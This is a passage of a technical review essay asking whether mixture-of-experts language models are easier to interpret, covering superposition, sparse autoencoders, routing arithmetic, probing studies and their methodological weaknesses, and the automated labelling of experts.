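# Does architectural sparsity make language models easier to interpret?

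## What is the argument that sparse models are easier to interpret?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or a piece of a word, from the text before it. Its abilities are encoded in billions of numerical weights that training sets automatically, and its developers generally do not know what computation those weights carry out. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network more practically, as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it, such as controlling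 it.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) observes that mixture-of-experts (MoE) models have become the dominant design for scaling up language models. An MoE model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. Developers adopted the design to save computation. Some interpretability researchers hope that the experts will also be ready-made units for analysis, each with a job that a person can describe. Others suspect that splitting a model into experts divides up the computation without giving each expert such a job.

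### Why interpretability needs units

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and check the description. A bad choice of parts undermines both later steps. Researchers have to break the network up because the number of internal states it can be in grows exponentially with its size, and nobody can search that many states without dividing the network into parts that can be understood separately. If a part is well chosen, a researcher can say when it becomes active and how it then affects the rest of the network. Together, the parts should also account for most of the network's behaviour.

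Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of alternating attention and feed-forward layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, and feed-forward layers work on each position separately. Each layer reads the vector, computes an update and adds it back, so the vector at any depth is the original token embedding plus all the updates so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and every layer communicates through it. The channel is crowded, since a single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

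Neurons, the individual numbers in a feed-forward layer's hidden activation, make poor units for interpretation, even though they are the obvious candidates, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic. Attention heads have the same problem as neurons, and whole layers are too coarse to be much use.

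The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties of the input that it represents) than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to pass features through a hidden layer with fewer dimensions than features, such as five features through two dimensions. When every feature was present most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were rare, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions. Overlap can cause errors because an active feature also produces a weak signal for the features it overlaps with. But two independent features that each occur in one token in a hundred coincide in only one token in ten thousand, so overlap seldom causes problems for rare features, and language has many of them.

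A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the packing afterwards. It is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds x from the list:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is its strength on this input, and b is a constant offset. Training penalises reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths, and the second penalty keeps the number of active features small. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion data points and dictionaries of up to 131,072 features. The resulting features were much easier to interpret than the neurons. But SAEs take a lot of computation, since each layer needs its own, and they lose information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment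 in which inserting a 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4 made it predict text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Much of the appeal of experts is that they are already part of the model, so no second network is needed to find them.

One way to test a candidate unit is ablation, which means removing its contribution and measuring what changes. Some researchers set the contribution to zero. Others, including Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, freeze it at its average value.

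In a language model's last step, a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts the final residual vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an intermediate vector, or to one component's update, to list the tokens that vector favours. The results can be misleading, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method fails to produce plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

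Direct logit attribution (DLA) measures only how much a component raised or lowered the logit of one particular token t. The attribution is A = ṽ · uₜ, where uₜ is the unembedding vector for t and ṽ is the component's update after a linear approximation of the model's final normalisation step.

### One token through an MoE layer

A dense model runs its whole feed-forward layer on every token. An MoE layer has N experts instead, each a feed-forward network with its own neurons, and a router that chooses among them. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, set out the standard procedure. The router multiplies the token's vector x by a small learned matrix, which yields one score sᵢ per expert. A softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

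pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The layer then keeps the k largest of these (top-k selection). A selected expert gets the weight gᵢ = pᵢ and every other expert gets gᵢ = 0. The output of the layer is the weighted sum

y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is what expert i computes from x. An expert with zero weight need not run at all, which is where the saving comes from. The layer adds y to the residual stream and the token moves on.

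In an invented example, the residual stream has two dimensions, a token has x = (1, 2), and two of the layer's four experts are active.

| Expert | Router vector | Score sᵢ | Softmax pᵢ | Weight gᵢ | Output Eᵢ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | (−1, 4) |
| 3 | (−2, 1) | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | does not run |
| 4 | (1, −1) | −1 | 0.03 | 0 | does not run |

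Each score is the dot product of an expert's router vector with x. For expert 3, this is −2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 0. Experts 1 and 2 have the highest scores, so the layer's output is 0.64 × (2, 0) + 0.24 × (−1, 4) = (1.04, 0.96). The residual stream goes from (1, 2) to (2.04, 2.96). Some models rescale these two weights to sum to one, which would make them 0.73 and 0.27.

Many recent models add shared experts, which run for every token regardless of the router's scores. The layer's output is then the weighted sum above plus the unweighted sum of the shared experts' outputs. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, used shared experts to hold common knowledge that the routed experts would otherwise each have to learn. They also made the routed experts smaller and more numerous, arguing that with only 8 or 16 in a layer, each receives tokens that cover too many kinds of knowledge. Replacing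 16 experts, two active, with 64 quarter-sized experts, eight active, takes the same computation and raises the number of possible combinations from 120 to about 4.4 billion. Smaller experts might be easier to interpret because each could do something narrower. Shared experts work against interpretability because each is in effect a small dense layer, and since it runs for every token, we can't learn anything about it from the routing.

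Routers need some discipline in training. Left alone, a router may settle on a few favourites, and the neglected experts then never get enough training to become useful, a failure known as routing collapse. Uneven traffic also creates bottlenecks when the experts sit on different chips. Developers therefore add a load-balancing loss to the training objective. The version that Fedus and colleagues use, for a router with k = 1, is

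L = α · N · Σᵢ fᵢ · Pᵢ

where fᵢ is the fraction of tokens in a batch that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average softmax value for expert i over the batch, and α is a small constant, 0.01 in their models. Perfectly even routing makes every fᵢ and Pᵢ equal to 1/N, and the loss is then just α.

With two active experts, fᵢ becomes expert i's share of all selections. Suppose every token in a batch had the scores in the table. Then f₁ = f₂ = 0.5, the sum is 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.44, and the loss is 0.01 × 4 × 0.44 = 0.0176, compared with 0.01 for an even spread. The fᵢ are counts and carry no gradient, so training acts through the Pᵢ and lowers the probability of the busiest experts. *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of that company's models, describes another way to balance the load, which uses a separate bias for each expert. Neither method takes account of what the tokens are about.

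"Sparse" has other meanings in this literature. Routing sparsity is the ratio of active to total experts in a layer, so a smaller ratio means sparser routing. The ratio is 2/4 in the example, 0.25 in Mixtral-8x7B and about 0.06 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Weight sparsity means that most weights are zero. In the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. An MoE model is dense by that standard, since nearly all the weights inside its experts are nonzero. Activation sparsity means that few neurons are active on a given input, regardless of how many weights are zero.

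### The four premises

The case for MoE models as the more interpretable kind rests on four premises.

1. The routing choice is discrete and visible.
2. Each expert receives only part of the data.
3. A smaller share of features per expert lowers the pressure for superposition.
4. Expert outputs add up, so an observer can attribute effects to each expert separately.

If all four premises hold, an expert should be easy to locate, narrow in its inputs and relatively clean inside, and its effects should be separable from those of its neighbours. This does not strictly imply that the expert has one describable job, because the premises are mostly about which parameters run when (computational modularity), while the conclusion is about parts with distinct jobs (functional modularity).

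Visibility is the least controversial of them. For the token in the table, the routing record is "experts 1 and 2", one of six possible pairs, and it is exact. An SAE's list of active features is a second network's estimate and contains some error. The routing record takes no extra work to keep and exists for every token in every MoE layer. It shows where a computation ran, but not what the computation was.

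If the load is even, each routed expert processes only about k/N of the tokens. That is half of them in the toy layer, and about a sixteenth in the model trained in *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026), which has 128 experts in a layer and activates eight per token. Herbst and colleagues also argue that the router acts as a filter, so that the tokens reaching an expert are related in meaning or syntax. An even load doesn't guarantee this, because a router that assigned tokens at random would satisfy the load-balancing loss perfectly and give every expert a random sample of the whole language. Whether real routers sort tokens by anything a person would recognise is an empirical question.

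Most of the theory supports the claim about superposition, and the reasoning comes from Elhage and colleagues in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In a dense layer, every neuron uses computation on every token. A neuron reserved for a rare feature would be idle nearly all the time, so sharing neurons between features is more efficient. In an MoE layer, idle experts use no computation, so the network can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation and gains less from sharing them. On this account, superposition exploits the gap between how often neurons run and how often features occur, and an MoE model narrows that gap by running each expert on only some tokens.

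On this reasoning, the gain comes from having extra neurons. If an existing layer with 1,600 neurons and 16,000 features is split into sixteen experts, each expert gets 100 neurons and, at best, 1,000 features, so there are still ten features per neuron. But Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, report less superposition in toy MoE models even at equal total size, so extra neurons may not be the only source of the gain. They also warn that superposition differs from having polysemantic neurons. Features can be at right angles to one another, and so not interfere, while each is still spread across several neurons.

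The example shows how the experts' contributions to a logit add up. Suppose a candidate next token has the unembedding vector (1, 0.5), and ignore normalisation. Expert 1 wrote 0.64 × (2, 0) = (1.28, 0) to the residual stream, which adds 1.28 to that token's logit. Expert 2 wrote (−0.24, 0.96), which adds −0.24 + 0.48 = 0.24. Expert 1 therefore supplied 1.28 of the layer's 1.52. This breakdown is convenient. A dense layer's output is also a sum, with one term per neuron, but experts give fewer and larger terms, two here where a dense layer might have thousands. The calculation covers only direct effects. If a later layer uses expert 1's output to change the logit, DLA attributes that change to the later layer.

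### Who expected this, and when

The expectation that sparse models would be easier to interpret predates nearly all of the evidence. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues discussed MoE models as an example while looking for ways to build models without superposition. They reasoned that most neurons serve specialised circumstances, so German-specific neurons need not run on French text, nor Harry Potter neurons on scientific papers. They concluded that "we should expect MoE models to have less superposition". They added that MoE models were not necessarily the right path, but used them to show why a competitive model without superposition remained plausible.

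A year later, much of the same team had given up on the architectural approach. Bricken and colleagues had trained models to have sparse activations, in the extreme case letting only one neuron fire at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why with a toy model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together and each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and guesses among three options otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two options and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so a polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss even without superposition.

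Those experiments were on neurons, not experts, and an expert containing hundreds of neurons can do more than switch on and off. But the same tradeoff can arise whenever a model has too few units of any kind. A model with fewer experts than topics may well predict better by giving each expert several unrelated topics than by giving each one topic and neglecting the rest. I think this result is too strong to leave out of the optimistic case, because it shows that a model can have less superposition without having units that each mean one thing, and the optimistic case tends to treat the two as the same.

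By January 2025, the idea had returned in a more cautious form. Sharkey and colleagues briefly suggested that with enough experts and sparse enough activation, "experts may become individually interpretable". They also warned that many attempts to build in interpretable activations had reduced performance and let superposition back in. Elsewhere in the review, they argue that networks don't divide naturally into architectural components such as neurons, heads or layers. Experts are architectural components too, so anyone who proposes them as units has to show why they should work better. Herbst and colleagues tried to do so in 2026 and reached the strongest version of the claim, that MoE models are inherently interpretable at the level of the expert.

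The argument faces three objections. First, experts share a residual stream, so each one reads a vector that every earlier component has written to, and features that are separate inside different experts can interfere with each other once they enter the stream. Second, an expert works on one token position at a time, so it depends on attention heads for any information from the rest of the text. Third, developers train the router for prediction loss and balance, not for meaning. The full objective that Wang and colleagues give for a standard MoE model consists of the prediction loss, the load-balancing loss and a term that regularises the router's scores.

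## Are the neurons inside experts less polysemantic?

Researchers have used both toy networks and real language models to test the claim that MoE models need less superposition. In a toy network, the experimenter chooses the features and can measure exactly how the network stores each one. Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, so experiments there instead test whether a classifier can detect a known concept from a single neuron. Both kinds of experiment favour MoE models, but the classifier tests give experts some advantages unrelated to how monosemantic their neurons are.

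### Superposition in toy experts

Chaudhari and colleagues added experts and a router to the toy networks that Elhage, Hume and colleagues had used to study superposition. An input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The router picks k of the E experts, and each active expert e squeezes the input into m dimensions and tries to rebuild it:

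hᵉ = Wᵉx, x̂ᵉ = ReLU((Wᵉ)ᵀhᵉ + bᵉ)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The model's output is the weighted sum of the active experts' outputs, and training minimises the squared error, with more weight on important features. Column i of Wᵉ, written Wᵢ, is the direction in which the expert stores feature i. Its length is about 1 if the expert stores the feature fully and 0 if the expert doesn't store it.

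To measure superposition, they computed the fraction of a dimension that each feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over every feature in the expert, including i. A feature at right angles to all the others scores 1. If an expert has a single dimension and stores two features in it as +1 and −1, each scores 1/(1 + 1) = ½. A related measure, features per dimension, is the sum of the squared lengths divided by m, and a value above 1 indicates superposition.

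In the main comparison, every network had 100 features to store and 20 hidden dimensions in total. The dense network kept all 20 dimensions together, and the MoE networks divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network stored the most features per dimension, and this number fell as the number of experts rose. This is partly because two features stored in different experts can't interfere inside either one, whereas any two features in the dense network can.

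The paper attributes the trend to routing sparsity, but this comparison hardly varies it. The three MoE networks activated 1 of 4, 2 of 10 and 5 of 20 experts, for ratios of 0.25, 0.2 and 0.25. What changed was the number of experts and their size. The score itself is also open to doubt. For an MoE network it is

(1/k) Σₑ pₑ |Wᵉ|² / m

and the paper describes pₑ in two ways, as the probability that expert e runs and as its average weight after rescaling. The probabilities would sum to k, and the factor 1/k would cancel that out. The rescaled weights sum to one, and then the factor 1/k would cut the score of the 20-expert network to a fifth whatever its experts had learned. On that reading, some of the downward trend is arithmetic.

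The MoE networks stored features more cleanly, but the dense network rebuilt its inputs more accurately at every level of feature rarity. The difference in loss was about 0.03 to 0.08, and it narrowed as experts were added. Chaudhari and colleagues also show that an MoE network could in principle avoid superposition entirely and still match a dense one, if it had a separate expert for every combination of features that can occur together. With 100 features, five of them active at a time, that would take about 75 million experts.

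A second set of experiments did vary the ratio. In dense toy networks, a slight change in a feature's rarity or importance can abruptly switch the network from ignoring the feature to giving it its own dimension, or from that to storing it in superposition. Elhage and colleagues called these switches phase changes. Chaudhari and colleagues looked for them in networks with two or three features and one active expert, training ten networks at each setting and keeping the best. With one expert in total, the boundaries were sharp. With two or three, they mostly became gradual, and one expert tended to specialise in the most important feature and store it cleanly. These networks kept the same active size while their total size grew with the number of experts, so sparser routing always came with more capacity, and this experiment doesn't isolate the ratio's effect either.

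The router's starting weights strongly affected which features each expert stored cleanly. In networks of four experts, an expert whose router vector began aligned with one feature stored that feature cleanly and no other. When the first expert began with the five most important features, it stored four of them cleanly, while the other three experts stored none of theirs cleanly. In a larger test with ordinary random starting weights, 461 of 1,000 experts stored no feature cleanly and 387 stored exactly one, although each had ten dimensions. Assigning features to experts at the start reduced the number with no clean features only to 335. When all features were equally important, experts stored them all in superposition. An MoE network can therefore have less superposition on average while a large share of its experts have no clean features.

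However, the toy networks can't show anything about individual neurons. Each expert's hidden layer in these networks is a linear map, and rotating it leaves the output unchanged, so nothing favors aligning features with neurons. Testing whether experts in real models have single-concept neurons requires a different method.

### Detecting a concept from one neuron

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the text from a model's activations. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, restricted the probe to k neurons, where k now counts neurons and not active experts. The method, k-sparse probing, measures how widely a network spreads a concept. It starts with tokens that have the concept (y = 1) and tokens that lack it (y = 0), and scores each neuron j by how much its average activation differs between the two groups:

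aⱼ = | E[hⱼ | y = 1] − E[hⱼ | y = 0] |

The probe is a logistic regression whose only inputs are the k neurons with the largest aⱼ. Suppose one neuron averages 2.0 on nouns and 0.1 on other tokens, while another averages 1.5 and 1.2. Their aⱼ scores are 1.9 and 0.3, so a noun probe with k = 1 uses the first. If a probe with one neuron is nearly as accurate as a probe with 64, the network has something close to a dedicated noun neuron. If accuracy keeps rising with k, the information is spread across neurons.

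The usual measure of success is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that have the concept) with recall (the share of tokens with the concept that the probe flags). A perfect probe scores 1, but a probe that flags every token still scores 0.67 when half the tokens in the sample have the concept.

A high score at k = 1 is limited evidence that a neuron is monosemantic. It shows that the neuron separates the concept from the other tokens in the sample, but the neuron may also respond to things outside the sample. For example, the polysemantic neuron that Bricken and colleagues found could appear to detect only HTTP if the sample were all source code.

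### Twelve models and 58 concepts

Herbst and colleagues applied k-sparse probing to six MoE models and six dense ones. They used 58 concepts, made up of 16 parts of speech, 12 features of LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics), 20 features of program code and 10 properties of plain text, such as whether a token is all capitals. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without, and set aside a quarter of them for testing. They trained probes with k = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 on every layer of each dense model and on every expert in every layer of each MoE model. A concept's score is that of the best layer in a dense model or the best expert in an MoE model.

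They paired the models by the number of active parameters, those that run for each token, and chose pairs from the same family where they could. The number of candidates in the table is the number of routed experts per layer times the number of layers.

| MoE model | Active / total experts | Ratio | Candidate experts | Dense partner | Candidate layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 / 128 | 0.06 | 6,144 | Qwen3-4B | 36 |
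| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4 / 65 | 0.06 | about 3,000 | Llama-3.2-3B | 28 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 6 / 66 | 0.09 | about 1,800 | Llama-3.2-3B | 28 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 / 64 | 0.125 | 1,024 | OLMo-1B | 16 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 / 32 | 0.125 | 768 | Ministral-3-3B | 26 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 / 8 | 0.25 | 256 | Pythia-12b | 36 |

The MoE model scored higher than the dense model in every pair, on nearly every concept, and the gap was widest at k = 1. Experts often came close to their best score with a single neuron, while dense layers needed several. Scores also varied less between concepts in the MoE models. The MoE models with the sparsest routing scored highest. Mixtral scored higher than its dense counterpart but noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B.

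The differences are moderate. Average F1 scores in the main comparisons run from roughly 0.80 to 1.00 for both kinds of model, so the gap at k = 1 is at most about 0.2. The averages for different routing ratios all fall between about 0.90 and 1.00, so Mixtral and the sparsest models differ by at most about 0.1. A dense model whose best neuron averages around 0.8 on these concepts still detects them fairly well with a single neuron.

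### How much of the gap is the router's work?

For MoE models, Herbst and colleagues trained and tested each probe only on the tokens that the router had sent to the expert being probed. They acknowledge that the router has already coarsely filtered these tokens. This method is reasonable for describing an expert, since its neurons never run on other tokens. But it makes the comparison with dense models unfair, because a dense neuron has to separate the concept from the whole sample without a router filtering it first.

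Routing can raise a neuron's F1 score without making the neuron more selective. Suppose a neuron fires on 90% of tokens with a concept and 30% of tokens without it. In a dense model, on 2,500 tokens of each kind, it makes 2,250 correct detections, 750 false alarms and 250 misses, for an F1 of 0.82. If a neuron with the same rates is inside an expert that receives 500 tokens with the concept and 50 without, it makes 450 correct detections, 15 false alarms and 50 misses, for an F1 of 0.93. Ignoring the neuron and flagging every token the expert receives would give an even higher F1 of 0.95.

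That last figure suggests a problem with the design. The original sample is balanced, but the filtered one may not be, and the published method does not rebalance it. Picking the best expert for each concept then favours experts whose tokens nearly all have the concept, because a high F1 is easiest to get on those tokens.

The search also favours MoE models. For each concept, it picks the best of 1,024 experts in OLMoE but the best of only 16 layers in its dense partner, and luck tends to raise the best of many noisy scores more than the best of a few. The scores for experts are noisier too, because each expert receives only some of the tokens. With even routing, an OLMoE expert would get 625 of the 5,000 tokens, leaving about 156 for the test, compared with 1,250 for a dense layer. Suppose every probe had a true accuracy of 0.85 and the errors were independent. The best of 1,024 experts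 would then appear to reach about 0.94 by luck, and the best of 16 layers about 0.87. This example overstates the effect, since real experts differ in quality. The effect arises only if Herbst and colleagues used the test scores to pick the best expert, which they don't specify. Still, the bias is large enough to matter when the reported gap is under 0.2.

Both problems get worse as routing gets sparser. The models with a ratio of 0.06 have thousands of candidate experts, each receiving a small fraction of the sample, while Mixtral has 256, each receiving a quarter of it. So filtering and searching would tend to produce the same trend that Herbst and colleagues attribute to cleaner neurons. Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B also differ in many other ways. Mixtral's experts have 14,336 neurons each and Qwen3's have 768, different developers trained the two models on different data, and Herbst and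 colleagues ran Mixtral at reduced numerical precision.

Taking the best expert can be defended on the grounds that the experiment aims to find the upper limit for each architecture, and that researchers who want to find a concept in a model will naturally look in the best place. Pure luck is also a less likely explanation for the best scores, because for some concepts around 40 experts in a layer came within 95% of the best score in OLMoE and Qwen3. But a concept that a probe can detect in 40 of OLMoE's 64 experts doesn't belong to any one of them, which is a problem for anyone hoping to identify a separate role for each expert.

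A fairer test would also sort a dense model's tokens into 64 groups, by clustering their residual vectors, then train probes within each group and keep the best. This would closely match what the router does, because its scores are a linear function of the residual vector. If dense neurons then did as well as expert neurons, the sorting would explain the experts' advantage, and the result would no longer be evidence that experts have less superposition inside. A routing decision combined with a neuron might still be a useful detector, since an observer can see both.

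### The comparison within one family

Herbst and colleagues compare two open models from the same developer to address the objection that MoE models do better simply because they have more total parameters. OLMoE-1B-7B has about as many total parameters as the dense OLMo-7B and uses only about a seventh as many per token, yet its probes scored higher. They take this as strong evidence that sparse routing matters more than raw capacity.

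It does count against the simplest version of the objection. But the comparison uses the same filter and the same search, across 1,024 experts in OLMoE but only 32 layers in OLMo-7B, so those problems remain. OLMoE also has half as many layers, and the two models were trained on different data. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studied the same pair, reports that OLMo-7B learned from 2.5 trillion tokens and OLMoE from 5 trillion, in a mixture with more code and mathematics. This difference is especially important because 32 of the 58 concepts concern code or LaTeX, and a model that has seen more of both might well have cleaner neurons for them, whatever its architecture.

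In their preprint, Herbst and colleagues called reduced polysemanticity a direct result of architectural sparsity. The conference version makes a weaker causal claim, describing it as better explained by sparsity than by total parameter count alone, which is closer to what the experiment can support. Establishing the stronger claim would require training models that differ only in their routing ratio on the same data, then probing them without the filter.

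### Which neurons matter during training

Wang, Li and colleagues compared OLMoE and OLMo-7B by a different route. They tracked which neurons contribute to factual predictions as training goes on, using 906 prompts that cover 12 relations, such as a country and its capital. Their measure, Gated-LPI, defines the importance of a neuron as the amount by which its contribution v raises the log-probability of the correct word w:

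I(v) = log p(w | x + v) − log p(w | x)

For a neuron inside an expert, v includes the router's weight. These scores were computed at successive checkpoints, and the top 1% of neurons at each checkpoint were compared with the top 1% at the next.

OLMoE developed a stable core of important neurons during training, unlike the dense OLMo-7B. Between 100,000 and 600,000 training steps, consecutive checkpoints shared on average 25.3% of their top feed-forward neurons in OLMoE and 6.1% in OLMo-7B. OLMoE's overlap had risen to 44.2% by the end of its training at 1.2 million steps. Gains in importance were also more concentrated in OLMoE, where the 1% of neurons that gained most accounted for 48.9% of all gains, compared with 26.4% in OLMo-7B.

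When Wang, Li and colleagues removed the top 1% of feed-forward neurons, performance on the prompts fell by 35.5% for OLMoE and 96.2% for OLMo-7B. Removing the ten most important attention heads reduced performance by 9.4% for OLMoE and 50.4% for OLMo-7B. They conclude that the MoE model stores knowledge in a more distributed and robust way.

These findings are only indirect evidence about polysemanticity. A neuron can stay important throughout training and still respond to several unrelated things. Stability would help an analysis of one checkpoint remain useful at the next, but it doesn't make the neuron easier to describe. If knowledge really is more distributed in OLMoE, the model could be harder to interpret, because a fact that survives the loss of the most important neurons can't be traced to a small set of neurons.

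Routing may also explain part of the result for feed-forward neurons. If the removed neurons are scattered across many experts, each prompt is affected only by those in the experts it is routed to, while in a dense model every prompt is affected by all of them. Routing can't explain the result for attention heads, because attention is dense in both models. That result suggests that something besides sparse experts also contributes, and the differences in data, training length and depth are obvious candidates. Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge the difference in data as a possible confound.

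### Later tests

The closest thing to a replication is *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026), which used k-sparse probes to look for concepts related to personalisation. MoE models again beat dense models with similar active parameters, and the gap was still wide at k = 1. This extends the finding to concepts less superficial than capital letters or LaTeX fractions. But the paper relies on the same kind of probe, so it provides little evidence about whether the method is fair.

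The same paper also compared models with crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on two models at once to find features that both models share and features that only one has. Within a model family, the MoE version separated personalised features better than the dense one. Across families, however, Mixtral did worse than a Llama model with a similar number of active parameters, and the paper limits its conclusion to models of the same family. Most of the pairs in the experiment by Herbst and colleagues consist of models from different families.

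A more general crosscoder comparison gives less support to the idea that neurons inside experts are less polysemantic. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found far fewer features specific to the MoE model than to the dense one, and the MoE-specific features were active on more tokens than the shared ones. If individual neurons in experts represented narrow concepts, one might expect many MoE-specific features, each rarely active. But the crosscoder recovered only about 87% of the variance in the activations, and nobody had yet checked what the features meant. The paper concludes that the method needs more work before it can properly compare such different architectures.

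The most direct counter-evidence comes from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which includes a preliminary look at two recent Qwen models. One activates 10 of 512 experts and the other 8 of 256, ratios of about 0.02 and 0.03, so both are sparser than anything Herbst and colleagues tested. If sparser routing keeps making neurons less polysemantic, the neurons in these models should be among the least polysemantic. The researchers traced which neurons influenced particular predictions and inspected them by hand. In many layers a single routed expert dominated, and its neurons tended to share a theme. But the model seemed to represent a feature as a combination of a few neurons within that expert, which suggests polysemanticity inside it. Neurons in the shared expert also played an important role and were largely polysemantic. This handful of examples is too small to overturn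 the probing results, but it is a reason not to assume their trend continues in ever sparser models.

On balance, the evidence still suggests that neurons in MoE models are somewhat less polysemantic, mainly because the probing results agree across six pairs of models and have held up on new concepts. The size of the difference is unknown, as is how much of it comes from sparse routing itself.

### From clean neurons to whole experts

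If the neurons inside experts are less polysemantic, a researcher who had traced a behaviour to one expert could read its neurons more easily and might not need to train a sparse autoencoder for that expert. Removing one neuron would also be less likely to disturb unrelated behaviour. These would be real gains, but only in interpreting individual neurons, and OLMoE's experts contain about a million of them. Experts were appealing as units of analysis because OLMoE has only 1,024.

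Herbst and colleagues further argue that if most neurons in an expert represent single concepts, and the router sends the expert a coherent family of tokens, then the expert as a whole should perform a recognisable task. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the second condition, which probing individual neurons can't establish. An expert could have one neuron for Greek letters, another for football clubs and a third for semicolons. Each neuron would pass a probe at k = 1, but the expert would have no single task. *RouterInterp* proposes that real experts are much like this, each specialising in a collection of separate, fine-grained features rather than one broad domain.

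An expert may also have a coherent role even when its neurons are hard to interpret one at a time. The neurons in the dominant Qwen experts shared a theme, although individual features seemed to be spread over several of them. Individually interpretable neurons are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent expert. They also don't guarantee that a layer's output to the residual stream is interpretable. In one comparison, a standard MoE model's output coordinates were less interpretable than a dense model's, scoring 0.268 against 0.375. To find out whether an expert has a describable role, researchers have to test the expert itself, as Herbst and colleagues go on to do by generating natural-language labels for hundreds of experts.

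## What does a single expert do?

Before anyone labelled experts one by one, researchers argued about whether experts divide text by topic. In 2024 Mixtral's developers examined which experts processed tokens from each source in the Pile, a text collection with labelled sources such as arXiv, GitHub and PubMed. They found little difference between experts and concluded that routing follows syntax more closely than topic, as Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde recount in *RouterInterp*. The developers of OpenMoE, another open model, found that routing depended largely on the identity of the token. Herbst and colleagues contrast these findings with reports from OLMoE's and DeepSeek's developers, who described experts that prefer broad domains such as coding or biology.

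The share of tokens each expert processes may explain some of the disagreement. With an even load, each Mixtral expert processes a quarter of all tokens, and few topics make up that much of the Pile. An OLMoE expert processes an eighth and a Qwen3-30B-A3B expert a sixteenth, so a preference for certain topics could be easier to detect in those models.

Whether experts seem to specialise by topic also depends on how researchers summarise the data. Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 sources in the Pile. They divided each source's share of an expert's tokens by that source's share of the whole text, so a ratio of 1 means no preference. Most ratios were close to 1, but a few experts had much higher ratios for GitHub or arXiv. Averaging over a whole layer would hide almost all sign of these domain experts. More recent work looks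 for divisions finer than a topic.

### Labels from an expert's strongest outputs

Herbst and colleagues had a language model write a short description of what each expert does. They covered every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and three of Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 1,100 experts in all.

The method starts by finding text that shows the expert at work. A large router weight isn't enough, because the router may choose an expert that then outputs a vector close to zero. Herbst and colleagues therefore scored each token by the length of the vector that the expert adds to the residual stream:

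g(x) · ‖E(x)‖

In the invented layer from the first section, expert 1 has a weight of 0.64 and an output of length 2, for a score of 1.28. Expert 2 has a weight of only 0.24, but its output has length 4.12, so its score is 0.99. Ranking by router weight alone would make expert 2 look much less important than it is.

They cut two million tokens of the Pile into 32-token sequences, scored each sequence by its highest-scoring token, and kept the top 40 sequences for each expert. They gave Gemini 3 Flash Preview 20 of these, with the expert's tokens marked, and the three tokens that the expert promoted most at each sequence's highest-scoring token, according to the logit lens. The model then wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. To test the label, they gave it to the same model with ten more of the expert's top sequences and ten top sequences from other experts in the layer, and the model judged which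 sequences fitted the label.

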